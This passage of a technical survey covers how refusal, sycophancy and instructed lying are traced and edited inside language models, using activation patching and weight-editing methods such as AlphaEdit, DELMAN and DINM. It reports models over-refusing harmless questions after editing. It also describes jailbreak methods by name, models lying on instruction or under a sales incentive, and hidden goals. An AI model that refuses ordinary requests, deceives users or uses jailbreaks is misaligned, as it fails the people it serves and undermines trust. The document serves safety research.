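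Even names don't always meet these conditions. Yan and colleagues measured the similarity in Llama 2 for 100 facts, scaled so that the original key scored 1. Rewording the subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally brought the score below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Putting 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt gave scores between 0.2 and 0.9. Some keys for different people, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, overlapped when they shouldn't have. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) argues that *C* itself makes edits generalize poorly when they concern several facts about one subject.

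Yan and colleagues stop relying on the model's own keys and train a small add-on module to bring different forms of the same subject closer together, with a gate that controls whether the edit is applied at each token. This raised success on reworded and lengthened prompts by up to 66.4 percentage points. A similar module for sycophancy would have to group together disputes about sums, diagnoses and poems, which have much less in common than two forms of a country's name.

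### A behavior might have its own key

The dilemma applies only if the key is ordinary, and a behavior's key might not be. The formulas require a feature that is present wherever the edit should apply and rare everywhere else, but that feature need not be a name. Suppose a model internally detects harmful requests, and the second coordinate in the example records the result. A request for help making a poison could then have the key (10, 3), just as the landmark did. ROME's edit would affect other harmful requests with similar keys at nearly full strength, and ordinary prompts at only 10%.

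An editor could also make such a feature stand out by averaging over many requests. If we add a third coordinate for the topic, with the same usual size as the second, two harmful requests might have the keys (10, 3, 2) and (10, 3, −2). An edit based on the first request alone would reach the second at 43% strength. An edit based on their average, (10, 3, 0), would reach both at full strength, because averaging cancels out the topics and keeps the shared feature. If the shared feature is weak, however, the average is an ordinary key and the same dilemma applies.

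Yan and colleagues measured subjects, so their results don't show whether harmful requests share a feature this strong. The feature would also have to be available in the layer the editor changes, at a position every request has, such as the end of the user's message.

Even a strong feature could be too broad. An edit keyed to apparent harmfulness could also block an answer to the pharmacist's question about drug combinations, and one keyed to insistence could make the model reject valid corrections. To make the model keep its answer only when the user is mistaken, an editor would need a key that also reflects whether the original answer was correct.

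## Tracing harmfulness, sycophancy and deception to parts of the model

Causal tracing of facts starts by adding noise to the subject of the prompt. Prompts that trigger a behavior often have no such subject, so researchers have adapted the method to study harmful requests, sycophancy and lying.

### Tracing with pairs of prompts

Researchers usually replace the noise with a second prompt. They find two prompts that are as alike as possible but lead to different behavior, such as the same question with and without a user's opinion. They then copy activations from one run into the other, as before, and measure how much the behavior changes.

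The direction of copying determines what activation patching tests. Suppose a model answers wrongly only when the user states an opinion. Copying activations from the run with the opinion into the run without it tests whether those activations are sufficient to cause the wrong answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether they are necessary for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* stresses that the two tests are not symmetric. For example, if two layers carry the same signal, either may be sufficient even though neither is necessary.

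The score has to change too, because a refusal or a flattering reply has no single correct wording. Researchers often make the model choose between two short answers and compare their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* notes that a matched pair of prompts makes this easy, because the second prompt provides a natural alternative answer. Logits are also safer to use than probabilities, which exaggerate effects near a threshold. For refusals, researchers can instead score a set of typical opening words, or compare the model's predictions for every possible next token.

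All of these choices can bias the result. Requests for help with a bomb and with a book differ in topic as well as harm, so a site that only carries the topic may look important for harmfulness. A score based on a few refusal words misses refusals that begin differently, while a score based on every possible token counts changes unrelated to refusing. Researchers also tend to keep only the prompts on which the model shows the behavior, so their results describe only those prompts.

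Some studies pair responses instead of prompts. They give the model one question followed by either an agreeing or a disagreeing answer, and compare the activations. In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) point out that this comparison can confuse the effect of sycophancy with the effect of which answer is given, so they keep the answer the same and vary only whether the user has stated a belief.

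### Harmful requests

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones that differed in a few words, so that a tutorial on making a bomb became a tutorial on making a book. They copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful run in six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their score covers every token *w* in the vocabulary:

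$$\mathrm{IE} = \sum_w |P_{\text{harmful}}(w) - P_{\text{harmless}}(w)| - \sum_w |P_{\text{swapped}}(w) - P_{\text{harmless}}(w)|$$

A positive value means that the swap moved the model's prediction toward the one it makes for the harmless prompt.

The effect was near zero in the middle layers, rose in the late layers and turned negative in the last one. Late MLP layers accounted for most of the positive effect, which reached about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only 0.01 in Llama-3.2-3B. Most attention layers had almost no effect. The last quarter of the prompt's tokens mattered most.

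Ganguli and Moraffah also swapped small blocks of neurons within the MLP layers, and in most models no layer clearly stood out. They conclude that a sparse set of neurons acts as a gate for harmful output. But if swapping a whole MLP layer has an effect and swapping small blocks of it does not, the effect could just as well be spread over many neurons. Each block also consisted of consecutively numbered neurons, a grouping that is useful only if such neurons have related functions.

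There are other reasons for caution. In the bomb and book example, swaps in two of the late layers changed the model's most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither word looks like the start of a refusal or a tutorial. The layer results are also puzzling. If a swap replaces the whole residual stream at every position, the model should produce the harmless prompt's output whichever layer is swapped, because everything later depends on what was swapped in. Effects near or below zero suggest that the swaps were incomplete or that the tokens of the two prompts didn't line up. Four of the six models were also base models without instruction tuning, so they may have little refusal to trace.

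*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that this score combines: whether a model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and whether the model uses that information to refuse. The paper compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of 18 Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

To measure recognition, they trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only what a single attention or MLP layer adds to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream *h* into logits *z* partway through the network, as if the model were about to answer, and compared a set *R* of refusal tokens with a set *C* of compliance tokens:

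$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

A layer's contribution to refusal is the change in this score when the layer adds its output. The researchers subtracted the average contribution on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, so a layer that pushes toward refusal equally on all prompts has a difference of zero.

Classifiers detected harmfulness better from attention outputs than from MLP outputs in all 36 models, with the largest gap in the early layers. In every instruction-tuned model, however, MLPs produced more of the refusal signal in total than attention did. Instruction tuning didn't consistently make harmfulness easier to detect, but it increased the MLPs' refusal signal in all 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. It also shifted this signal to later layers, with the median share from the last quarter of the network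 rising from 23% to 64%. In models that reason before answering, MLPs produced little refusal signal during the reasoning and a great deal just before the first word of the answer.

These measurements are correlational, so Weng and colleagues also inserted attention outputs from a harmful prompt into the run for a matched harmless prompt. They then repeated this while holding selected later MLP layers at their original outputs. The table shows how many of 100 harmless prompts each model refused, with reasoning turned off.

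| Model | No swap | Attention swapped | Attention swapped, MLPs held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |

In three of the four models, information from attention caused refusals mostly through later MLPs. Holding later attention layers fixed instead removed much less of the effect. The importance of the exact choice of MLP layers varied by model. In Gemma, the selected layers blocked 82% of the effect of these swaps on the refusal score, compared with 74% for a random set of later MLP layers. In Qwen3, the figures were 65% and 30%. The evidence therefore supports a stage of processing more strongly than a specific layer.

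Both studies point to late MLPs, but they measure different things. Ganguli and Moraffah show which parts make the prediction after a harmful prompt differ from the prediction after a harmless one, whatever the difference is. Weng and colleagues show where harmfulness becomes easy to read and which parts turn it into refusal words. An attention layer can make harmfulness readable without changing the next token by itself, so the two accounts of attention are mostly compatible. They still conflict somewhat, because in the later study swapping even a single attention layer tended to shift the refusal score.

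The distinction matters for editing because the same harmful answer can have different causes. Weng and colleagues found that the jailbreak ReNeLLM, which wraps a harmful request inside another task, weakened both the harmfulness and refusal signals. PAIR and AutoDAN left more of the harmfulness signal intact, but the MLPs still added little to the refusal signal. An edit that strengthened the model's response to perceived harm would presumably help more against PAIR and AutoDAN.

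The results also suggest that a harmfulness key might exist, since classifiers can detect harmfulness just before the model answers. But a feature that a classifier can detect may still be too weak for an edit to use. The components that write refusal are also concentrated in later layers than the ones fact editors usually change.

### Whether sycophancy is one behavior

Researchers have to define sycophancy before they can trace it to parts of a model. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguish three behaviors. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's error, such as the claim that 18 − 12 is 5. In genuine agreement, the model agrees with a user who correctly says 6. In sycophantic praise, the model flatters the user, for example by saying "You are brilliant", whether or not the user's answer is right. The researchers used only questions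 that the model answers correctly when nobody states an opinion, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

They computed a steering vector for each behavior at each layer and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise vector stayed nearly perpendicular to both in all layers.

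Sycophantic agreement always ends in a false answer here and genuine agreement in a true one, so the vectors might separate falsehood from truth rather than sycophantic from genuine agreement. The steering results count against this. Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement made the model accept many more false claims but barely changed how often it accepted true ones. A general push toward falsehood should have made it reject true claims as well. Steering each of the other behaviors also left the rest nearly unchanged, and the pattern held in two smaller models.

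Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026, *Gotta Catch them all*) divide agreement further into three modes, according to whether it seems to serve harmony, approval or the avoidance of conflict. They tested Gemma 2 in 948 situations involving social pressure, using a neutral system prompt and a persona for each mode in every situation. From layer 14 onward, simple classifiers told the modes apart perfectly using the model's activations, while a classifier given only the text of the replies was right 57.8% of the time.

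Each persona had its own system prompt, so the perfect score may reflect traces of the prompt's wording in the activations. The researchers therefore removed the personas and used only the situations to create pressure. Classifiers still reached 96.7%, but wording could also explain this score, since situations that create different kinds of pressure are worded differently.

The causal tests are more informative for editing. The modes were furthest apart at layer 18, but removing the directions specific to each mode had little effect there. The same removal was about 80 times more disruptive at layer 22 for one mode and at layer 26 for another, though still less than 7% as disruptive as zeroing the whole layer. By contrast, adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift in behavior for approval-seeking, 86% for harmony and 40% for conflict avoidance. An editor could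 therefore find directions that reliably produce a form of sycophancy and still not remove it by deleting them. The modes also share a dominant direction, which may help sustain the behavior.

### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, followed a user's opinion through the network, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They used multiple-choice science questions in three versions. The first only asks the question. The second adds a user's opinion favoring a wrong answer, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The third contains no opinion but swaps the labels of two answers, so the right answer moves from D to B.

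The third version is a control. The model changes its answer from D to B in both altered versions, but only one of the changes is sycophantic. The researchers copied the residual stream at the prompt's last token from the plain run into each of the others, one layer at a time, and calculated

$$\bar{\Delta}(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

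where Δ is the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the altered run's answer. A value of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer.

With swapped labels, the score stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped, whereas it began to rise around layer 12 with a stated opinion. Information about the opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model selects an answer, and influences which answer the model retrieves.

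Swapping individual attention heads showed the same two stages. Late-layer heads had similar effects in both altered versions (correlation 0.85), which suggests that they retrieve whatever answer the model is about to give. A few earlier heads had an effect only when there was an opinion. Without the control, all of these heads would have looked like sycophancy heads, and an editor who targeted the late ones would have interfered with answering in general. Disabling a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, more heads carried the opinion.

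Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same when the model wrote free-form answers to trivia questions. The early heads also carried the user's opinion when the user gave it in a second turn or described the favored answer without naming it. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the original answer and promoted another. A user who says "No, that's wrong, I'm certain of it" also proposes no alternative, so editing the heads that carry stated opinions might not change how the model responds. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that, in Gemma 3 conversations with pushback, the heads whose activations best predicted sycophancy attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, including the user's disagreement.

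These results are a problem for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit because those methods change MLP matrices, while attention heads carry the opinion to the answer. An MLP edit might still counteract the opinion after it arrives, just as editing a layer can override a fact that came from other layers. That edit would add a correction without changing the source of the behavior.

MLPs do seem to play some part in sycophancy. Hassani and colleagues studied three mixture-of-experts models, in which MLP layers consist of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. They define sycophancy as a change of answer that a stated belief causes, and measure it by the "belief push":

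$$\Delta = (\ell_{\text{agree}} - \ell_{\text{disagree}})_{\text{belief stated}} - (\ell_{\text{agree}} - \ell_{\text{disagree}})_{\text{no belief}}$$

Here ℓ is the logit of the answer that agrees or disagrees with the user. If the model would have given the same answer anyway, the push is zero, even if that answer agrees with the user.

The researchers swapped activations in both directions and selected components that passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency. All the attention and expert blocks they selected were in the upper half of the network:

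| Model | Attention blocks | Expert blocks | Individual heads | Individual experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 8 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Granite | 6 | 3 | 13 | 6 |

The zero for Qwen may reflect a limit of the method. That model has shared experts that process every token, so a comparison of which experts the router chooses can't detect them.

They then tried to remove the sycophancy at these sites while the model ran. Subtracting a fixed amount of the belief direction removed 31% to 42% of the push, but accuracy on the math test GSM8K fell to between 65% and 75% of its original level. Subtracting only as much of the direction as each activation contained removed 60% to 87% of the push and kept GSM8K at 92% or more, although MMLU scores fell to between 80% and 86%. The form of the change therefore mattered a great deal, even at the same sites. The researchers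 also trained a gate to decide how much to subtract. The version they selected started from every component instead of the traced ones, but ended up acting on the traced ones. All these results concern the single token at which the model picks an answer, so they don't show what would happen in a longer reply.

### Sycophancy as ordinary updating

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that agreeing with a user's false claim is an excessive form of the useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information.

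In the first test, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed the same wrong claim more often when it was attributed to an expert or a reference work than when it was attributed to the user. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference, which counts against the idea that the model agrees in order to please. Models that resisted users also tended to resist better sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 was wrong to resist some of them.

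To see whether the two tendencies share parts of the model, the researchers looked for individual weights that support sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much setting it to zero would increase the loss ℓ on sycophantic answers:

$$\Delta \ell \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

A large positive value means that removing the weight would make the answer less likely. They excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the top 1,000 of the remaining weights, about one in ten million, to zero.

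This reduced sycophancy on questions, wordings and kinds of pressure that were absent from the examples used to choose the weights. Scores on reading, factual and coding tasks stayed close to their original levels. By the standards of this reference, the edit was broad, but it was not selective, because the models also became less likely to accept a correction from a reliable source when their first answer was wrong.

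Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only examples of models following reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as those selected for sycophancy. Two selections for sycophancy with different random samples shared 70% to 85% of their weights, so the weights for the two tendencies overlap substantially but far from completely.

This need not conflict with the finding that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separable. In the experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues, the model already had the right answer, so genuine agreement didn't require changing it, whereas useful updating starts from a wrong answer. An edit could therefore make a model harder to correct even if it still agrees with users who confirm its right answers. Consistent with Vennemeyer and colleagues' results, Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that factual sycophancy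 shares a mechanism with excessive praise for a user's work or excessive validation of a user's views.

### Lying on instruction

Deception is harder to study because researchers need the model to lie reliably. The simplest way to get it to lie is to instruct it to. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) gave LLaMA-2-70b-chat simple true-or-false statements with system prompts that asked for either honest or false answers. They counted the model as lying only if its accuracy was well below 50%, since a model has to distinguish true statements from false ones to be wrong that often.

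When told to lie, the model tended to answer "False" directly but to put filler words before "True", which distorted a score based on the next token. The researchers fixed this by writing the start of the reply themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". The best lying prompts then brought accuracy below 5%, while some honest prompts reached 95% or more. The same prompts worked poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

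Copying attention activations from the honest run into the lying run at layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Within those layers, the researchers used 50 examples to pick out 46 heads, 0.9% of the model's total. Copying only these heads gave 83% accuracy on scientific facts, compared with 64% for copying all the heads in the five layers. On other topics, accuracy ranged from 40% for inventions to 72% for companies. Copying in the opposite direction, from the lying run into the honest run, made the honest model answer falsely.

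In earlier layers, classifiers trained to recognize true statements under the honest prompt also worked under the lying prompt. After about layer 23, many gave the wrong answer almost every time. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether a statement is true and then reverses the result.

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) examined this reversal more closely, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer they measured the direction that separates true statements from false ones, once with an honest prompt and once with a lying prompt. The two directions started out nearly parallel, became perpendicular in the middle layers and ended up almost opposite. This held across a wide range of the 156 versions of the lying prompt they wrote.

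Yang and colleagues also copied the average activations of selected attention heads from lying runs into honest runs. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the change in the model's answers and much of the rotation, while the same number of random heads had almost no effect. The researchers say this suggests that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, but doesn't show that the rotation causes the lying.

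The rotation isn't specific to lying. It also appeared when a system prompt told the model to agree with every user, and when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view. It did not appear in the same form when the model was wrong because it didn't know the answer. A rotating direction therefore seems to show that the model is converting an answer it has into a different one, which is often legitimate. The experiments that swapped attention heads concerned lying, so it is unclear whether the same heads handle changes of viewpoint. If they do, disabling them to prevent lies could also damage the model's ability to take another person's viewpoint.

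### What instructed lying leaves out

A model that gives false answers because the system prompt asks for them is following instructions. It isn't lying to achieve a goal of its own, and the experiment doesn't test when it would lie unprompted. The attention heads that researchers find this way may only reverse answers on request. Editing them could stop a model from writing dialogue for a lying character in a novel without making it more honest with users.

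Yang and colleagues partly address this by casting the model as a salesperson with an incentive to overstate a product's quality. The model makes false statements in this role without being told to lie, and similar internal patterns appear. However, both the role and the incentive still come from the prompt.

Tracing deception also requires deciding what counts as a lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes to be false. It accepts three kinds of evidence for a belief: information earlier in the conversation, the model's answer when it is under no pressure, and training known to have instilled the belief. A falsehood is contextual if the conversation alone reveals it, as when a model misreports the result of a tool it has just used. Otherwise it is introspective. For example, if two models deny having a hidden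 goal in identical words and only one has it, the conversation alone doesn't show which denial is false.

True-or-false statements about cities and chemical elements avoid this difficulty because any capable model should know the answers. For a hidden goal, researchers would have to establish what the model believes before scoring any swaps. Even then, the definition excludes true statements meant to mislead, and Hollinsworth and colleagues don't try to identify an intention to deceive. So far, tracing has located parts of models that produce false answers under particular prompts, a much narrower result than locating a disposition to deceive.

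Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the layers that best separated harmful from benign prompts were not the layers where intervening changed refusal most. Hase and colleagues similarly found that tracing a fact is little help in choosing where to edit it.

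## Fact editors applied to refusal and truthfulness

Few researchers have tried to change a behavior with an editing method built for facts and measured the result. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this in an appendix, using AlphaEdit as a baseline for its own method, which turns steering vectors into weight edits.

### AlphaEdit with harmful prompts as keys

The edit changed the second MLP matrix of a single layer, a third of the way through the network. That is layer 10 in a model with 32 layers. Sun and colleagues needed a substitute for each thing that AlphaEdit normally takes from a fact:

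- **Keys:** the activations that enter the matrix when the model processes harmful prompts (*K*<sub>1</sub>).
- **Values:** the MLP outputs the same layer produces on refusal responses (*V*<sub>1</sub>).
- **Keys to protect:** the activations from benign prompts in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions (*K*<sub>0</sub>).

They computed the projection from *K*<sub>0</sub> so that the edit would avoid directions that benign prompts use. They then calculated Δ*W*, the change to the matrix *W*, with AlphaEdit's usual formula for a first edit, changing only the inputs. The gap to close was *V*<sub>1</sub> − *WK*<sub>1</sub>.

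The refusal tests used harmful requests from AdvBench, each with one of two jailbreaks applied. GCG adds text found by a gradient search, and the stronger ADV-LLM uses a language model trained to write such additions. The main truthfulness test was TruthfulQA, scored by how often the model gives a truthful answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. The table shows the results in percent. "Other skills" is the average score on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions.

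| Model | Test | No edit | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Refusals under GCG | 70.0 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Refusals under ADV-LLM | 29.8 | 30.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Average refusals | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Other skills | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Expert-FACTOR (second truthfulness test) | 41.5 | 40.7 |
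| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Other skills | 65.8 | 66.3 |

The edit had almost no effect, good or bad. Some weight edits can change refusal in this Llama 2 model, since Steer2Edit raised the average to 88.2%, though it also made the model somewhat worse at other skills.

### Possible reasons for the failure

Sun and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that AlphaEdit's null-space projection is "too restrictive for behavioral control". The other is that AlphaEdit edits one MLP layer, whereas safety behavior depends on many layers and on attention as well as MLPs.

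The first explanation fits the earlier prediction that an edit with an ordinary key fades when it has to avoid the common directions. But the appendix doesn't include a run without the projection. It also doesn't report how much of the intended change reached the harmful prompts, which would be easy to check by comparing Δ*WK*<sub>1</sub> with *V*<sub>1</sub> − *WK*<sub>1</sub>. If the two are close, the projection didn't block the edit and something else caused the failure. If Δ*WK*<sub>1</sub> is near zero, either the projection or the penalty on large updates blocked the edit. The default projection, built from Wikipedia facts, removes very little, but one built from Alpaca prompts could remove more.

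*AlphaSteer* (2025) is evidence against the general claim that a null-space constraint is too strict for refusal. It trains a matrix Δ and adds Δ*h* to the model's activation *h* while the model runs. The training aims for

$$\Delta h_{\text{benign}} \approx 0, \qquad \Delta h_{\text{harmful}} \approx r$$

where *r* is a direction that produces refusals. *AlphaSteer* reports more refusals than other steering methods across a wide range of jailbreaks, with benign activations largely unchanged. A paper on a rival method, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), is less favorable. It found that AlphaSteer made a worse trade-off than its own method on all three models it compared, especially Qwen 2.5 7B. Still, the constraint seems to leave enough room for refusals, at least when a method changes activations instead of an MLP matrix.

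The values may be a bigger problem. AlphaEdit normally searches for a value that produces the new answer, but Sun and colleagues instead recorded what the layer writes during refusals. Writing the same thing at a harmful prompt may not cause a refusal. In the instruction-tuned models that Weng and colleagues studied, most of the MLPs' refusal signal typically came from the last quarter of the network. A layer a third of the way through might contribute little to refusal, in which case the edit could install its values perfectly and still have no effect.

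On the choice of layer, another experiment by Sun and colleagues gives some support to their second explanation. They varied the attention and MLP parts of their own edits separately, with no null-space constraint and with every layer available. MLP edits alone improved refusal and truthfulness much less than attention edits. However, these edits strengthen or weaken what each component already contributes, so the result doesn't rule out that an MLP edit that adds something new could work.

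### DELMAN: a dangerous word as the subject

*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) had already changed refusal by editing MLPs in the same Llama 2 chat model. It did this by giving each harmful request a subject. For each of 200 requests from the benchmark HarmBench, GPT-4 picked out the word or phrase most likely to lead to a harmful answer, such as "bomb".

From there, DELMAN closely follows MEMIT. The key is an average over five generated sentences that contain the word. Gradient descent finds a value that makes the model answer the request with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." MEMIT's formula then writes the pairs into layers 7 and 8. To keep the word usable in harmless contexts, the search for the value *v* includes a second term:

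$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \big[-\log P_v(\text{refusal} \mid q) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_v(\cdot \mid q_u)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid q_u)\big)\big]$$

Here *q* is the harmful request and *q*<sub>u</sub> is a neutral question of the form "What is bomb?". The KL term measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions after the neutral question. It serves the same purpose as ROME's penalty on changes to predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a".

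The researchers attacked the edited models with GCG and two other jailbreak methods, AutoDAN and PAIR. They compared DELMAN with LoRA, which is a light form of fine-tuning, and with LED, which fine-tunes selected layers. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded and the scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

| Model | Defense | Successful attacks | MT-Bench |
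|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | None | 82.1 | 6.77 |
| Vicuna 7B | LoRA | 23.2 | 5.64 |
| Vicuna 7B | LED | 8.8 | 3.70 |
| Vicuna 7B | DELMAN | 6.7 | 6.84 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 23.2 | 6.89 |
| Llama 2 7B | LoRA | 8.6 | 6.90 |
| Llama 2 7B | LED | 2.6 | 5.80 |
| Llama 2 7B | DELMAN | 0.1 | 6.31 |

These averages include three sets of harmful requests that the edit did not use. Edits based on one category often helped with others too. For example, an edit based on chemical and biological requests reduced successful attacks involving misinformation. To explain this, the researchers plotted the keys of harmful words and found that different categories overlapped substantially. This supports the idea that harmful requests share a feature an editor can use, although a plot of a few dimensions can make keys look closer than they are.

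There is less evidence on selectivity. DELMAN's main tests of side effects were MT-Bench and seven standard tasks, such as summarization and sentiment analysis. None of these is designed to test whether the model will still answer a pharmacist who mentions a dangerous drug. The neutral question protects one harmless use of the word, but there are many others. A harmful request that avoids telltale words might also get past the edit, unless its wording produces a similar key.

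DELMAN succeeded by editing early-to-middle MLP layers, so the choice of layers alone probably doesn't explain AlphaEdit's failure. Unlike the AlphaEdit test, DELMAN optimized its values, took its keys from particular words, used MEMIT's softer protection of old keys instead of a projection, and edited two layers. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time. A good start would be to repeat the AlphaEdit test with an optimized value, and then without the projection.

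### DINM: editing without a subject

Other researchers concluded that harmful prompts lack the kind of subject these methods need. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, left ROME and MEMIT out of their comparison because both require an explicit entity, while a jailbreak can run to several sentences with no clear subject. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) left out AlphaEdit as well, for much the same reason. These exclusions are based on judgments about how the methods work, not on experimental results. DELMAN gets around the problem at least partly.

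Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit from 540 harmful questions in nine categories and 48 attack prompts. In one attack, a villain explains an evil plan in detail, and the harmful question is inserted as the plan. The editing method is given one combination of question and attack. The researchers then test the edited model on that prompt and on four variations: the question alone, the question with a new attack, a new question with the old attack, and a new question with a new attack. A trained classifier judges whether each answer is safe.

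Their own method is DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring). It runs the model on a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt and chooses the layer where the hidden states differ most:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \|h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\|_2$$

DINM then trains that layer's second MLP matrix for ten steps on the one example, to make the safe response more likely. Another loss term discourages changes to the model's answer to an unrelated, ordinary question. DINM also ends every user message with an added sentence that begins "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer."

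The other editors in the comparison included MEND and FT-L, which fine-tunes one MLP layer chosen using ROME's causal tracing results. The scores below are percentages of safe answers, except in the last two columns, which show question answering and summarization scores.

| Model | Method | Edited prompt | Average of four variations | Question answering | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
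| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | No edit | 44.4 | 43.5 | 55.2 | 22.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | FT-L | 97.7 | 68.1 | 55.7 | 22.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | MEND | 92.9 | 62.5 | 55.3 | 22.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | DINM | 96.0 | 86.7 | 53.4 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-7B | No edit | 41.3 | 47.3 | 51.2 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | FT-L | 69.9 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 16.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MEND | 88.7 | 66.1 | 54.8 | 17.7 |
| Mistral-7B | DINM | 95.4 | 96.8 | 47.5 | 13.0 |

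(The paper lists FT-L's averages as 74.0% and 57.4%, but those figures also count the edited prompt. The table uses the four variations alone, as the paper does for the other methods.)

With just one example, DINM made models answer many new prompts safely, including questions from other categories. But the edited models were safer partly because they refused too much. When the researchers asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court, the models usually responded with an apology and a statement that they had no opinions or biases. Many of their answers after DINM editing were also repetitive. In one, the model correctly refused to explain how to sell stolen art, then repeated the same sentence about the law over and over.

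Like ROME, DINM picks one layer and changes the same kind of matrix, but it keeps little else of the method. It fine-tunes that matrix briefly, without a subject, a key, an estimate of ordinary keys or a formula for the update. Its results therefore suggest that a small, local weight change can affect refusal, but they are little evidence of whether a change calculated ROME's way would too.

### The added prompt and the choice of layer

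The added sentence accounts for much of DINM's success. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the sentence and the weight change separately. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to the edited prompt and to the hardest variation, which combines a new question with a new attack.

| Version | LLaMA2, edited prompt | LLaMA2, both new | Mistral, edited prompt | Mistral, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
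| No edit | 44.4 | 21.2 | 41.3 | 48.7 |
| Added sentence only | 62.7 | 55.3 | 60.9 | 74.8 |
| Weight change only | 97.8 | 52.2 | 99.1 | 60.6 |
| Both | 96.0 | 77.5 | 95.4 | 93.6 |
| Both, with a random layer | 96.9 | 60.1 | 70.6 | 62.1 |

DINM's weight change alone was nearly perfect on the prompt it was trained on. On new questions with new attacks, it did worse than the added sentence alone, which reminds the model to consider whether a request is reasonable. Combining the two did much better than either, so the edit generalizes somewhat, but a large part of DINM's breadth depends on the added sentence.

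Editing the random layer worked less well on new prompts, which the researchers take as evidence that locating "toxic regions" matters. That evidence is less convincing because DINM usually chose the same layer in each model: the last layer of Mistral for all 1,350 test cases, and layer 29 of 32 in LLaMA2 for 1,147 of them. A developer could therefore skip the search and choose a late layer. The method picks layers by the plain distance between two responses' hidden states, which favors late layers whatever the responses are about, because hidden states tend to grow longer as they pass through a network.

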